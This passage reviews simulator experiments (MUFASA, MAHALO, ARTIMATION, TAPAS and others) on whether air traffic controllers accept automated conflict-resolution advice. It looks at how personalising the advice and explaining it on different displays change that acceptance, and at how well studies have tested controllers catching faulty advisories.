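A model can predict how a controller would solve a conflict, but not how the controller will react when a machine proposes that solution or a different one. Two European projects, MUFASA and its successor MAHALO, tested these reactions in simulators. MUFASA varied the advice but not the display, and MAHALO varied both.

### Replays disguised as advice

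The MUFASA team tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the team simulated one. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland first solved a set of conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they worked through the same traffic, with the sector rotated and its entry and exit points renamed, and received advisories they believed were automated. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solutions. The other half replayed a colleague's solutions, which were safe but involved a different aircraft, a different type of instruction or a turn in a different direction. Westin reports that controllers did not recognise their own solutions.

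Each exercise covered two minutes of traffic at a single flight level, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. The advisory appeared on a simple solution space diagram, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
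|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences are statistically significant, meaning that differences this large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if it didn't matter whose solution it was. The percentages cover 512 advisories, or 32 for each controller. Westin describes only 16 exercises per controller, so controllers probably did them twice, once with an adviser that needed their consent and once with one that acted after 15 seconds unless they stopped it. The researchers found no difference between the two arrangements and combined the results.

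Traffic level affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in busy exercises and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a higher acceptance rate may reflect less checking rather than better advice.

Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution and 6.0 seconds to reject their own. The team had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly, since a bad match should be easy to spot. Controllers rejected their own solutions in a quarter of cases. Inconsistency from day to day probably explains part of that, but they might also have disliked advice from machines, or advice from anyone. To test this, Westin told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from an automated system and others from another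 controller. They preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their decisions in the simulator did not show this preference. With five people, only a very large effect would have been visible.

MUFASA is good evidence that controllers respond better to their own solutions than to clearly different ones. The researchers chose colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controller's own, so the gap of 18 percentage points may be larger than the gap between a controller's own solution and, for example, a group model's. Because every controller had the same display, the project also could not show whether a better explanation would have persuaded those who rejected a colleague's safe solution to accept it.

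### A fuller diagram for nine trainees

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, went on to vary the display as well as the advice. Nine trainee controllers in Sweden took part. If people reject unfamiliar advice because they cannot see why it makes sense, a more informative display should narrow the gap in acceptance between familiar and unfamiliar advice.

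Westin's thesis gives the details of what is evidently the same study. One display was the simple diagram from MUFASA, a thin ring that shows which headings are open at the aircraft's present speed. The other was the full diagram, which shows closed regions across the whole range of speeds. A trainee could judge from a region's shape how close the other aircraft was and in which direction. The measured conflict involved two aircraft on perpendicular tracks that would lose separation in 104 seconds. Each trainee received one advisory in his or her own style and one in an opposite style on each display, for 36 advisories in all.

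The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of the 18 in the opposite style. They accepted 13 of 18 with each display. The difference between styles is not significant, and a single changed decision would have moved any of these acceptance rates by more than 5 percentage points. The study was therefore too small to confirm or contradict the MUFASA result.

In the questionnaires, trainees said the full diagram helped them better understand why the system had suggested a solution, though they also found it more cluttered. Yet they accepted no more of the advice with it than with the other diagram. One explanation is that both diagrams showed the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, and would have looked the same whatever the system had advised. Westin points out that the displays did not explain why the system suggested one solution rather than another.

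### Three models and three displays

MAHALO used professional controllers and more kinds of advice. Westin and colleagues paired each of the personal, group and optimised models with each of the project's three displays. The first display showed a line for the advised heading, the second added a solution space diagram, and the third also added text that included the target closest point of approach (CPA).

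The experiment had a 3 × 3 within-participant design, meaning that every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation. The researchers could then compare each controller's own reactions to different advice, so a generally sceptical person did not distort the comparison. They used two conflicts, one in which the tracks met at 68 degrees (conflict A) and one in which they met at 134 degrees (conflict B). Each controller saw every combination once in each conflict, for a total of 18 runs in varying order.

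The project ran the experiment first in Italy and then in Sweden. Westin and colleagues count 34 controllers but found errors in the data of two, so the published results are based on 32, with 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other project papers give higher totals. Bonelli and colleagues list 20 controllers in the first simulation and 16 in the second, and MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* also mentions 16 in Malmö. Cocchioni and colleagues give both 35 and 36 in the same paper.

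During a run, an automated agent did the routine work, such as accepting aircraft into the sector and clearing them to climb. When it found the conflict, it advised a new heading for one aircraft. The controller could accept the advice, "nudge" it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. The simulator then paused while the controller rated how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to what they would have done, and how well they understood why the system had suggested it. The software also recorded the response time and the difference between the advised CPA and the one produced by the controller's final instruction. Controllers rated their workload at the end of the run.

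Only the Swedish controllers had a button to reject the advisory and work with the other aircraft. Bonelli and colleagues reported early on that outright rejection was rare in the first simulation, but this is little evidence of approval if the Italian controllers had no such button. Because of the button and the differences between the models, the researchers analysed the two countries separately.

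### The preferred advice differed from case to case

The personal advisories did not get the highest agreement ratings in every case, which suggests that matching a controller's style was not what mattered most.

| Site and conflict | Target CPA of the optimised advisory | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nm | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nm | No significant overall difference | |
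| Sweden, A | 10.7 nm | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nm | Personal, group | Optimised |

In Italy's conflict A, controllers generally accepted the optimised advisory unchanged and made small adjustments to the other two. The resulting closest point of approach (CPA) differed from the advised one by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice, 1.62 for personal advice and 1.52 for group advice. Surprisingly, controllers rated the optimised advisory as closer to their own solution than the personal advisory.

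Because controllers did not recognise the personal advice as their own style, its poorer result is only weak evidence against personalisation, but it does count against the claim that MAHALO's personal models captured what these controllers wanted.

In Sweden's conflict A, controllers usually accepted the personal advisory unchanged and answered it faster than the group one. They agreed with the optimised advisory about as much as the personal one but often adjusted it, changing its closest point of approach (CPA) by 2.02 miles on average, compared with 0.70 for the personal advisory, although the pairwise differences were not significant. Agreement and acceptance therefore measure slightly different things, since a controller can evidently approve of a turn in general and still want a different margin.

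The clearest evidence against the optimised model comes from conflict B in Sweden, where controllers agreed with its advice least, altered its CPA most and seemed to understand it less well. In Italy's conflict B, workload ratings rose as the advice differed more from the personal model, but no two models differed significantly.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's own final summary, says that personalisation affected controllers' responses, but not always in the same direction. One likely reason is that the two "optimised" models differed. The Italian advice came early with a fairly tight margin, while the Swedish advice came late with a wide one. A controller who has waited more than a minute and a half for advice has probably already formed a plan. The Swedish results could therefore reflect a dislike of late advice or wide margins rather than of optimised models,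 and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### How personal the personal advice was

Westin and colleagues call the personal models, which were built by hand, the least stable of the three, because each was based on only six solutions per conflict and most controllers had been inconsistent.

CORDIS notes that every advisory solved the conflict by turning one aircraft, whereas some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. Those controllers could never have received a truly personal advisory. CORDIS also warns that an advisory can steer controllers, who then compare the solution on the screen with their own plan instead of searching the traffic freely.

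Bonelli and colleagues describe the personal advisories differently, as exact replays disguised by changes of heading and callsign. This was the MUFASA method, and they wrote this description before the second simulation had finished. The main results paper says that the researchers derived the models from patterns in each controller's solutions. If so, a controller might have received a typical solution that he or she had never used. A replay can preserve a one-off mistake, while a pattern drawn from six solutions can lose the detail the controller cared about.

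### Why more information made no overall difference

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably when the display showed more information. They found no significant overall effect of the display in either country, and the trends that did appear were towards less favourable responses with more information.

This finding is limited because the researchers tested the model and the display separately only for agreement, workload, response time and changes to the CPA. For acceptance, similarity and understanding, they ran one test on all nine combinations of model and display. That test can show that the combinations differ, but not whether the model or the display caused the difference, and the follow-up comparisons they report are all between models. The paper therefore reports no separate test of whether the explanations improved understanding, which is what explanations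 are supposed to do.

The understanding ratings also had little room to improve. In Sweden's conflict A, the middle half of the ratings lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale for both personal and optimised advice, even when controllers saw only the line. An experienced controller may feel that a turn taking one aircraft behind another needs no explanation. Controllers were rating their own understanding, and nobody tested it, for instance by asking them to predict what the system would advise next.

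Controllers using the baseline display may have had more information than it showed. The simulator's tools followed those of the Maastricht control centre and included one for checking separation, which a controller might have used to work out the target CPA without the text. Each controller also saw each conflict nine times in the main session, after handling it six times by hand. A controller who recognised the conflict could remember what the diagram had shown in an earlier run and use it in a later run that showed only the line. Varying the order of the runs spreads this effect evenly, but it still makes the displays look more alike than they are.

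The samples were small, and each controller responded once to each combination in each conflict. Westin and colleagues give details only for significant results, so readers cannot use the data to rule out a benefit of any particular size from the diagram or the text. The experiment found no evidence of an overall benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Controllers near the target and far from it

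An average change of zero can also result from opposite reactions. Suppose a fuller display raises agreement from 60 to 70 for nine controllers and lowers it from 60 to 50 for nine others. The average stays at 60, although the display changed every controller's agreement.

Westin and colleagues measured how far each controller's average separation in the manual session was from the optimised advisory's target CPA. They divided the controllers at each site into a nearer and a farther half, then compared how the two halves had responded to optimised advice.

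The nearer group usually responded more favourably. In Italy's conflict B, with the full display, this group accepted more of the advice and rated it as more like their own. Their median change to the CPA was zero, against 2.57 miles for the farther group. In Sweden's conflict B, also with the full display, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both groups reduced the margin. The researchers describe a recurring pattern in which the nearer group responded the same or more favourably as the display gave more information, while the farther group tended to respond less favourably.

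A reasonable explanation is that the diagram and the text mainly told controllers how much separation the system was aiming for. A controller who prefers 7 miles is reassured by a target of 6.6, while one who prefers 10 can see at once that the advice is too tight. The ratings for conflict A in Italy fit this explanation well. With only the line, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the nearer group did. With the text, the order reversed, although the difference between the groups was then not significant.

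The researchers made this division after noticing that controllers' margins fell into two clusters, so it suggests a hypothesis more than it tests one. Each group had nine members in Italy and seven in Sweden. The dividing line also varied, so a controller whose preference was 1.5 miles from the target counted as far away in Italy's conflict B but near in the other three cases.

Seven measures, three displays, two conflicts and two sites make 84 comparisons between the groups. If the groups did not differ, about four of these would be significant by chance. The paper lists eleven, ten of them in the direction that the explanation predicts. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the eleven are not independent because the measures overlap. Six of them occurred with the text, one with the diagram and four with only the line. This gives some support to the idea that the stated CPA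 increased the difference between the groups, but the paper does not report a direct test, which would compare how much each group's responses changed from one display to the next.

In Italy's conflict B, agreement with group advice rose as the display gave more information, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. This result may be due to chance. It was the only significant interaction between model and display in 16 tests, where chance alone would produce about one, and the pattern did not appear in the other three cases. The evidence that the model itself affected agreement is stronger, since agreement differed significantly between models in three of the four cases, with p < 0.001 in two of them.

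### When lower acceptance is a good result

The farther group's reaction led the researchers to question the usual measure of a good explanation, which is whether it leads people to accept more of the advice. CORDIS describes a thought experiment in which a system gives poor advice. If the display shows how that system works, controllers should accept less of its advice. A transparent display should therefore raise acceptance only when the advice is good.

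The overall acceptance rate can be badly misleading. Suppose a system gives 100 advisories, of which 80 are good and 20 are faulty.

| | Brief display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Faulty advisories accepted | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Overall acceptance | 94% | 76% |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 88 |

With the full display, controllers' acceptance of the advice falls by 18 percentage points, but they make ten more correct decisions. A researcher who recorded only acceptance would therefore choose the display that leads to fewer correct decisions.

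Westin and colleagues argue that the optimal advice depends partly on the user's preferences, so even the rule "accept the good, reject the bad" is misleading. In their view, transparency should help the controller make an informed decision about whether the advice suits the situation, and understanding the advice better does not necessarily mean agreeing with it more.

This seems right for a choice of margin. In Sweden's conflict B, the farther group typically cut the target from 10.5 miles to a little over 7, which was still above the 5-mile minimum. A smaller margin usually means a shorter detour, and the optimised model was meant to keep detours small, so the controllers may well have improved its advice by that standard. It would be wrong to count their changes as a failure of the explanation.

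If the right decision is whatever an informed controller prefers, however, no result could show that an explanation had failed. A controller who understood an advisory but refused it out of habit would count as a success, even if the advisory would have shortened the flight by several miles without reducing safety. Researchers need some standard beyond the controller's preference. They could plant faulty advisories and compare how many of them controllers catch with each display. For safe advisories, they could ask controllers why they made a change and check whether the reason was true, or compare the distance flown before and after the change.

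MAHALO included no deliberately faulty advisories, so it could not test the prediction from Chen's theory that more information helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. According to that theory, lower acceptance can be a reasonable response to better information, but whether the MAHALO controllers who accepted fewer advisories were making better decisions has to be judged case by case.

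### What the displays did not explain

Westin and colleagues do not report telling controllers which model had produced an advisory, and the displays did not name it, so controllers very probably did not know. Withholding the source is sensible in an experiment on conformance, because controllers who read "this is how you would do it" might agree for that reason alone. In MUFASA, the researchers had to conceal the source because the method depended on controllers not recognising replays of their own solutions.

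MAHALO varied whose standard the advice best met, but because it concealed the model from controllers, it did not test whether telling them the standard would change their response. Westin's small study of human and automated advisers comes closest to such a test, but it compared the source of the advice rather than its aim.

None of the displays explained how the model's inputs led to its output. They did not show which aircraft had influenced the neural network, what change in the traffic would have altered the advice, or why the Q-learning agent had settled on a particular margin. Bonelli and colleagues called the text display "agent transparency", but it described the solution and its target rather than the agent's inner workings. The null result is therefore not evidence for or against heat maps, decision trees or divided rewards.

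The experiment came closest to testing the display of data and constraints. Its diagram showed which headings other traffic blocked, but did not list what information the model had used or lacked. Controllers had little reason to want such a list, because each conflict involved two aircraft at the same level and the published design includes no missing flight plans or wrong positions. A diagram that adds nothing in those conditions might still be useful when the data are faulty or several aircraft limit the options.

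### The guidelines and the data

Cocchioni and colleagues drew twenty guidelines from the project's experiments, controllers' comments and workshops. Some follow quite closely from the results. The researchers recommend separation distance as the setting to personalise, which fits the division into nearer and farther groups. They also warn that more transparency may lower acceptance and can show controllers how far the system's way of solving a problem differs from their own.

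Other guidelines are worded more firmly than the evidence justifies. According to one, controllers are more likely to accept and agree with a personalised system. MUFASA supports this, but in Italy's conflict A the optimised advice did better. According to another, advice shaped by the group's preferences does not further improve acceptance or agreement. But in Sweden's conflict B, group advice received much higher agreement than optimised advice and did about as well as personal advice. That would be a considerable benefit to a designer who could not build a personal model for every controller.

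Cocchioni and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion, that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". They write that the results favour highly personalised advice with little explanation, a combination that their four-cell table labels "Confusing AI".

The data are a poor basis for saying that controllers need less explanation for personal advice than for other advice, because explanation made little visible difference to either kind. In Sweden's conflict A, controllers said they understood personal advice well from the line alone, but the middle half of their ratings ran from 5 to 6 for both personal and optimised advice. In conflict B, they seemed to understand the optimised advice less well, and the text did not help. The middle half of their ratings ran from 3.8 to 6 with only the line and from 3 to 5.3 with the text.

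The claim also assumes that the advice is sound. The researchers knew this in the experiment, but a controller at work has to check each advisory, and a match with his or her own plan is only partial evidence. If the system has the wrong level for one aircraft and the controller has not noticed, the system may recommend the same turn the controller planned, even though both are based on the wrong level. A display that showed the level the system used would give the controller a chance to catch the error, even if the turn looked familiar.

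A later version of the guidelines softens this claim but keeps it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) combined MAHALO's findings with those of another project, ARTIMATION. They wrote in the guideline itself that personalised systems "may reduce the need" for transparency, but in their discussion they still found the highest benefits in highly personalised advice with little explanation, and held that an effective system does not necessarily require transparency. They left out the guideline about group advice. They also warned that the choice of parameters can make a solution optimal in the abstract but less so in a particular situation, which fits the difference between the Italian and Swedish models.

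Both versions recommend that a system optimise its solutions, take the controller's preferences into account, and explain any solution that goes against them. This is probably the most useful guideline, and the experiments give a reason for it, since controllers altered the optimised advice most where its margin was far from their own. The experiments do not show that the explanation would work. The farther group in Sweden learned that the system was aiming for 10.5 miles, but not what the extra 3 miles were for.

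## Experiments that compared ways of explaining the same advice

MAHALO varied the advice and the display together, and found no overall effect of the display. Other researchers kept the advice the same and changed only how much of the reasoning behind it people could see. Two of these projects measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Experts in one unanimously preferred the display with no explanation, while engineering students and staff in the other answered questions about the system much better when the display showed everything.

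### Four outcomes of an explanation

Controllers may like an explanation, understand the advice better because of it, accept the advice more often, or get better at accepting sound advice and rejecting faulty advice. Suppose a system with the wrong wind data advises a 10-degree turn that will leave two aircraft 4 miles apart, which is too close. A controller might like the tidy display, understand correctly that the system was trying to save distance, and accept the turn. The explanation would then count as a success in a study that measured only liking, understanding or acceptance.

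Ratings and interviews are enough to measure whether controllers like an explanation. Testing whether they understand it requires questions with right and wrong answers, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Software can record whether controllers accept an advisory, but researchers can measure whether they were right to accept or reject it only if they know which advisories are faulty.

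### A bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

The European project ARTIMATION compared three displays of the same kind of advice. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions and, over many rounds, keeps mostly the better ones and alters and combines them. Each candidate was a set of routes for all the aircraft. The algorithm scored each set on the duration of any conflict, the length of the routes, and the number of turns.

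The simplest display, which the team called the "black box", showed the chosen routes, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would conflict with another, based on the good and bad routes the algorithm had tried. A controller could use it to see how long a turn could be delayed. The storyboard showed each step in a series of pictures, with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" that showed what the controller would have to do after a delay.

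The heat map depended on where the algorithm had searched. A genetic algorithm increasingly tries routes similar to those that already score well, so an empty area on the map might be safe airspace that the algorithm had hardly explored.

According to CORDIS, the 21 participants took part between July and October 2022. They were almost certainly 11 experts and 10 students. The validation paper's methods section gives those figures, which match the paper's count of preferences and the figures in Cocchioni and colleagues, but its abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were close to finishing their training.

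In each exercise, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use, and answered questions. They did three exercises with each display, the first for practice. The table gives their average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
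| Solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Understood why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

In these figures, the explanations made the solution harder to read and had almost no effect on whether people felt they knew the reason for it. But the table may not include every participant. All twelve averages are consistent with nine respondents, and they do not match the separate averages that Hurter and colleagues report for how well each group understood how the system had generated its advice. Among experts, those averages fall from 4.0 for the bare solution to 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. Among students, they fall from 4.4 to 4.1 and 3.7. When the researchers combined the two statements, the bare solution scored significantly higher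 than the storyboard (p = 0.030).

Neither set of figures is evidence that the explanations improved understanding. But participants rated their own understanding, and a display that shows only a route raises few questions. Someone who sees rejected alternatives may wonder why the algorithm rejected them, and give a lower rating despite knowing more.

Participants also found the bare solution more acceptable than either explanation, meaning they liked it more and were more willing to use it. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

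The "performance" results are based on participants' opinions rather than measurements of their work. For example, participants rated whether the tool would help them solve conflicts faster. Participants drew a solution in every exercise, but Hurter and colleagues do not report whether the drawings were safe or how closely they followed the advice. The paper reports a strong correlation between "acceptance" and "human performance". Acceptance combined understanding, agreement with the solution and willingness to use the tool, while performance included trust, ease of use and self-rated work performance. A person who liked the tool would probably score high on both, so the correlation does not show that accepting the advice improved anyone's work.

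### Brain recordings and the gap between experts and students

The team also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. From alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, the researchers calculated

approach-withdrawal index = alpha activity at the right front − alpha activity at the left front.

A higher value was taken to mean a more favourable immediate reaction. Students had the highest values with the heat map (p = 0.07 against the storyboard and 0.10 against the bare solution). Experts had higher values with the storyboard than with the bare solution (p = 0.088). None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

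Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts reacted well to the storyboard at first and then judged it impractical, partly because they were used to simpler displays. That is possible, but new and colourful pictures could also hold attention without being useful at work. In the interviews afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the bare solution, as did six of the ten students. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard.

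Students rated all three displays as more acceptable than experts did, trusted the advice more and, particularly with the heat map, agreed with it more often. Experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard the system's had to surpass, while students gave the two equal standing. Students were also more likely to say that a different solution made them doubt their own, so they may have agreed more often partly out of deference. The experts' stubbornness would have been safer if the algorithm had been wrong, but the published design describes no deliberately faulty advice.

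The experts also objected to how the algorithm chose routes, which none of the displays explained. It tended to reroute as few aircraft as possible, whereas experienced controllers sometimes move several aircraft slightly so that no single flight bears the whole burden. The experts wanted to know what the algorithm was optimising, but the heat map and storyboard showed them only which routes were possible.

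Most participants thought the advice unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft. They could imagine using the solution alone when three or more were involved, but expected the fuller displays to take too long in complex traffic. Some complained that the heat map covered other information on the radar. Hurter and colleagues conclude that designers should leave explanations out when a controller must decide quickly, and use them in training or to review events afterwards.

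This fits what participants said, though the team did not test explanations in training or in planning. The paper nevertheless concludes that explanations make decisions more efficient in phases of work with less time pressure. Participants did suggest using explanations in such phases, but the experiment did not include any.

### TAPAS: explanations for tomorrow's traffic and for the next ten minutes

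The TAPAS project examined time pressure more directly by testing two jobs with very different deadlines. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe simulations with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation company. The project used three levels of automation from the European plan for air traffic management. At levels 1 and 2, a person starts every action, with more help from the system at level 2. At level 3, the system carries out its own decisions and the person monitors it.

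One job was flow management, which means preventing too many flights from entering a sector at once. Flow managers plan this the day before. A deep Q-network chose how long to delay flights on the ground, and a decision tree trained to copy it supplied arguments for each decision and for the alternatives. Flow managers could follow every step of the solution's calculation.

They found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure. They said they would not consult the step-by-step record during normal work, though it would probably be useful for training and certification. They were more interested in the effect on whole sectors, such as the total delay saved, than in the reasons for delaying one flight. They were willing to let the system act by itself at level 3 if it proved effective. Flow managers already rely on an algorithm called CASA to allocate delays, and they trust it because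 it solves the problem, even though they cannot see how it works.

The other job was resolving conflicts within the next ten minutes. TAPAS used the Barcelona conflict solver, this time in two sectors above Madrid, and did not explain to controllers how its neural network had reached a decision. One table showed the aircraft in conflict, their levels, the time to the closest point of approach (CPA), a severity score and any earlier instruction that had caused the conflict. Another table ranked the possible instructions.

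Controllers learned to use this display quickly and asked for even less information. They mainly wanted the two callsigns, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point of approach, the best solution, and the point at which the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They preferred to see one solution by default, with others available on request. When they disagreed with a solution, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict.

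Valle and colleagues drew several principles from the two sets of trials:

- Users gain trust mainly by watching a system perform reliably, and can lose it quickly after a bad failure.
- The less time users have, the less explanation they can use.
- Training needs more explanation than daily work.
- Users should be able to trace a summary back to the individual flights behind it.
- Seeing the effect of a solution before accepting it seems more valuable to users than an explanation.

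The last principle depends on a narrow meaning of "explanation". In Chen's theory, the expected outcome of an action is the third level of transparency, so a controller who wants to know the separation at the CPA and the point of return to the route is asking for transparency, even if they don't want the neural network explained.

TAPAS gives weaker evidence that controllers need no further explanation. The conflict trials had no version with more explanation, so this conclusion rests on controllers' opinions about information they had not used. Valle and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how often the controllers accepted the advice.

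In some runs at level 3, Valle and colleagues made the conflict system malfunction. Controllers noticed every time and solved the remaining conflicts themselves, as the team had expected of well-trained controllers. The team does not describe the malfunctions, and noticing that a system has stopped solving conflicts is probably easier than noticing that one plausible turn is wrong. Controllers worried that after years of monitoring they would lose the skill to take over, which a three-day trial could not test.

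JARVIS, a more recent European project, has also tested a digital assistant for resolving conflicts. Eight controllers took part, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. ENAC, the French civil aviation school that hosted the trial, says it aimed to assess AI's potential in conflict resolution and how AI fits into controllers' working methods. These aims do not include comparing explanations.

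### Testing understanding with questions

Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, tested people's understanding instead of relying on their own ratings of it. Berning started with the travel space representation, the map of safe places for an intermediate point, and added the reasoning of a route-planning algorithm to the display.

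The algorithm divides the airspace into square cells and finds those that the aircraft could reach at certain times without turning too sharply. It discards cells that would lead to a conflict or too much delay, then chooses either the shortest route through the remaining cells or the one with the most separation.

Participants began with only the proposed route and the map. Three further levels added information in one of two orders:

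| Level | Top-down order | Bottom-up order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible cells and how good each one is | Grid, heading limits and times the algorithm uses |
| 2 | Cells rejected for conflict or delay | Cells rejected for conflict or delay |
| 3 | Grid, heading limits and times the algorithm uses | Possible cells and how good each one is |

Both orders ended with the same full display. Ten students and staff from Delft University of Technology took part, none of them controllers. Each worked through five conflicts in both orders, with the traffic rotated to disguise the repeats. At every level they answered questions about where the automation would route the aircraft, which strategy it used, why it had left out a certain point, and which settings would have to change to make another point possible. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

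Every participant identified the goal or the planned route correctly from the start. On the other questions, participants gave more correct answers and were more confident as the display showed more, and the differences between the starting level and level 2 were significant. This is encouraging, because an explanation that raised confidence without improving accuracy would be dangerous.

Participants recognised the strategy sooner in the top-down order and predicted the effect of changed settings sooner in the bottom-up order. One would expect this, because each order first showed the information needed for the task it sped up. With the full display, the two orders did not differ significantly. The result suggests that designers should decide which question a controller needs to answer before choosing what to show first.

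The gain in understanding is probably smaller than the gain in scores. Berning counted "cannot answer" as not correct, even though the starting display often did not contain the answer. Participants also always moved from less information to more, so by the last level they had thought about the same questions several times. Both groups were faster in their second session, regardless of order, so they were still learning.

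Berning's test of whether participants understood the algorithm deserves wider use. Each conflict changed a different setting, such as the algorithm's cell size or separation limit, and participants were asked why the algorithm had ignored a particular point. To answer correctly, they had to identify a limitation that might make its advice worse. They did not have to accept or reject the route, so the experiment does not show whether they would have acted on that knowledge.

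Berning's results contradict ARTIMATION's less than they seem to, because Berning used static traffic and generous time limits. ARTIMATION's participants had at most a minute with a display. Berning's had up to seven and a half minutes for each conflict, long enough for an aircraft at 480 knots to fly 60 miles. A full explanation that is informative to someone with that much time can be a nuisance to someone with less.

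### Evidence from other kinds of supervision

Experiments in other fields have more participants and often use tasks in which the researchers know the right answer. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on safety-critical work, selected from 1,714 records. More than half were military, and only two came from civil aviation. Overall, the experiments suggested that transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

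Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* gives less support for transparency. It combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still help in some tasks and not in others. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for patterns across individual studies, which can all show effects in the same direction even when the average effect is too uncertain to establish.

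The evidence looks more favourable on the narrower question of whether transparency helps people use advice correctly. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that reviews and meta-analyses associate more transparency with more accurate use, without longer decisions or a higher perceived workload. One of these is Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* draws a similar conclusion, but notes that some studies found no benefit and that in at least one, people became less accurate because they were more inclined to agree with the system.

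Much of this work uses one task, in which a person chooses the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission with the help of automated advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that more transparency improved the accuracy of people's decisions about the advice, but that letting people choose the level of transparency was no better than fixing it. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions with two possible vehicles. Participants in ARTIMATION generally wanted to call up the tools on demand, and Cocchioni and colleagues advised letting controllers decide what to see and when. Given the transparency result, such a choice may make a display more pleasant without making decisions more accurate.

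Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the recommendation from the supporting information. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to help most without one. With more information, people also decided faster and reported a lower workload. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only participants with better control of their attention used the advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent.

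The faster decisions were choices between two vehicles for a mission, a simpler task than watching a whole sector, so they may not contradict the controllers who expected explanations to slow them down. In the simpler task, the extra information may save the person from working it out. In ARTIMATION, the heat map covered parts of the radar picture and competed with it for attention. The experiment also kept participants on each display for at least 30 seconds, so it could not have shown that an explanation helped them decide faster than that. Hurter and colleagues report no comparison of measured workload between the displays. Controllers' warnings about time and workload are therefore plausible, but neither ARTIMATION nor TAPAS properly tested them.

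Avoiding collisions is closer to controllers' work than choosing vehicles is. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found that transparency affected situation awareness and performance, but not mental workload, when people supervised an autonomous collision-avoidance system.

### Who tested faulty advice

The three air traffic studies measured the four outcomes as follows.

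| | Liking | Understanding | Acceptance | Correct acceptance or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurter and colleagues | Ratings and interviews | Participants' own ratings | Agreement, yes or no | Not reported |
| Valle and colleagues | Questionnaires and discussions | Controllers' opinions | Described, but without rates | Only whether controllers noticed a malfunction |
| Berning | Questionnaire | Questions with right answers, and confidence | Not measured | Not measured |

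Of the three studies, only TAPAS deliberately introduced faults, and it did not compare how well controllers found them when given different explanations. The studies therefore cannot show whether an explanation helps controllers catch a faulty advisory. The best evidence on that question comes from research on people choosing vehicles.

A controller experiment would need a fairly large sample. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calculated that 73 people were needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a small to medium effect of transparency on accuracy. By the same calculation, a study with ARTIMATION's 21 participants would detect that effect a little less than half the time.

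Such an experiment would also need to include more than one kind of fault, because a display can reveal some faults and miss others. ARTIMATION's heat map could not expose wrong data, because the team drew it from the algorithm's own search, which used the same data. If the data were correct but the algorithm searched too few routes, a display like Berning's could show which cells the search had left out.

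## Interviews and observation: what controllers ask to see

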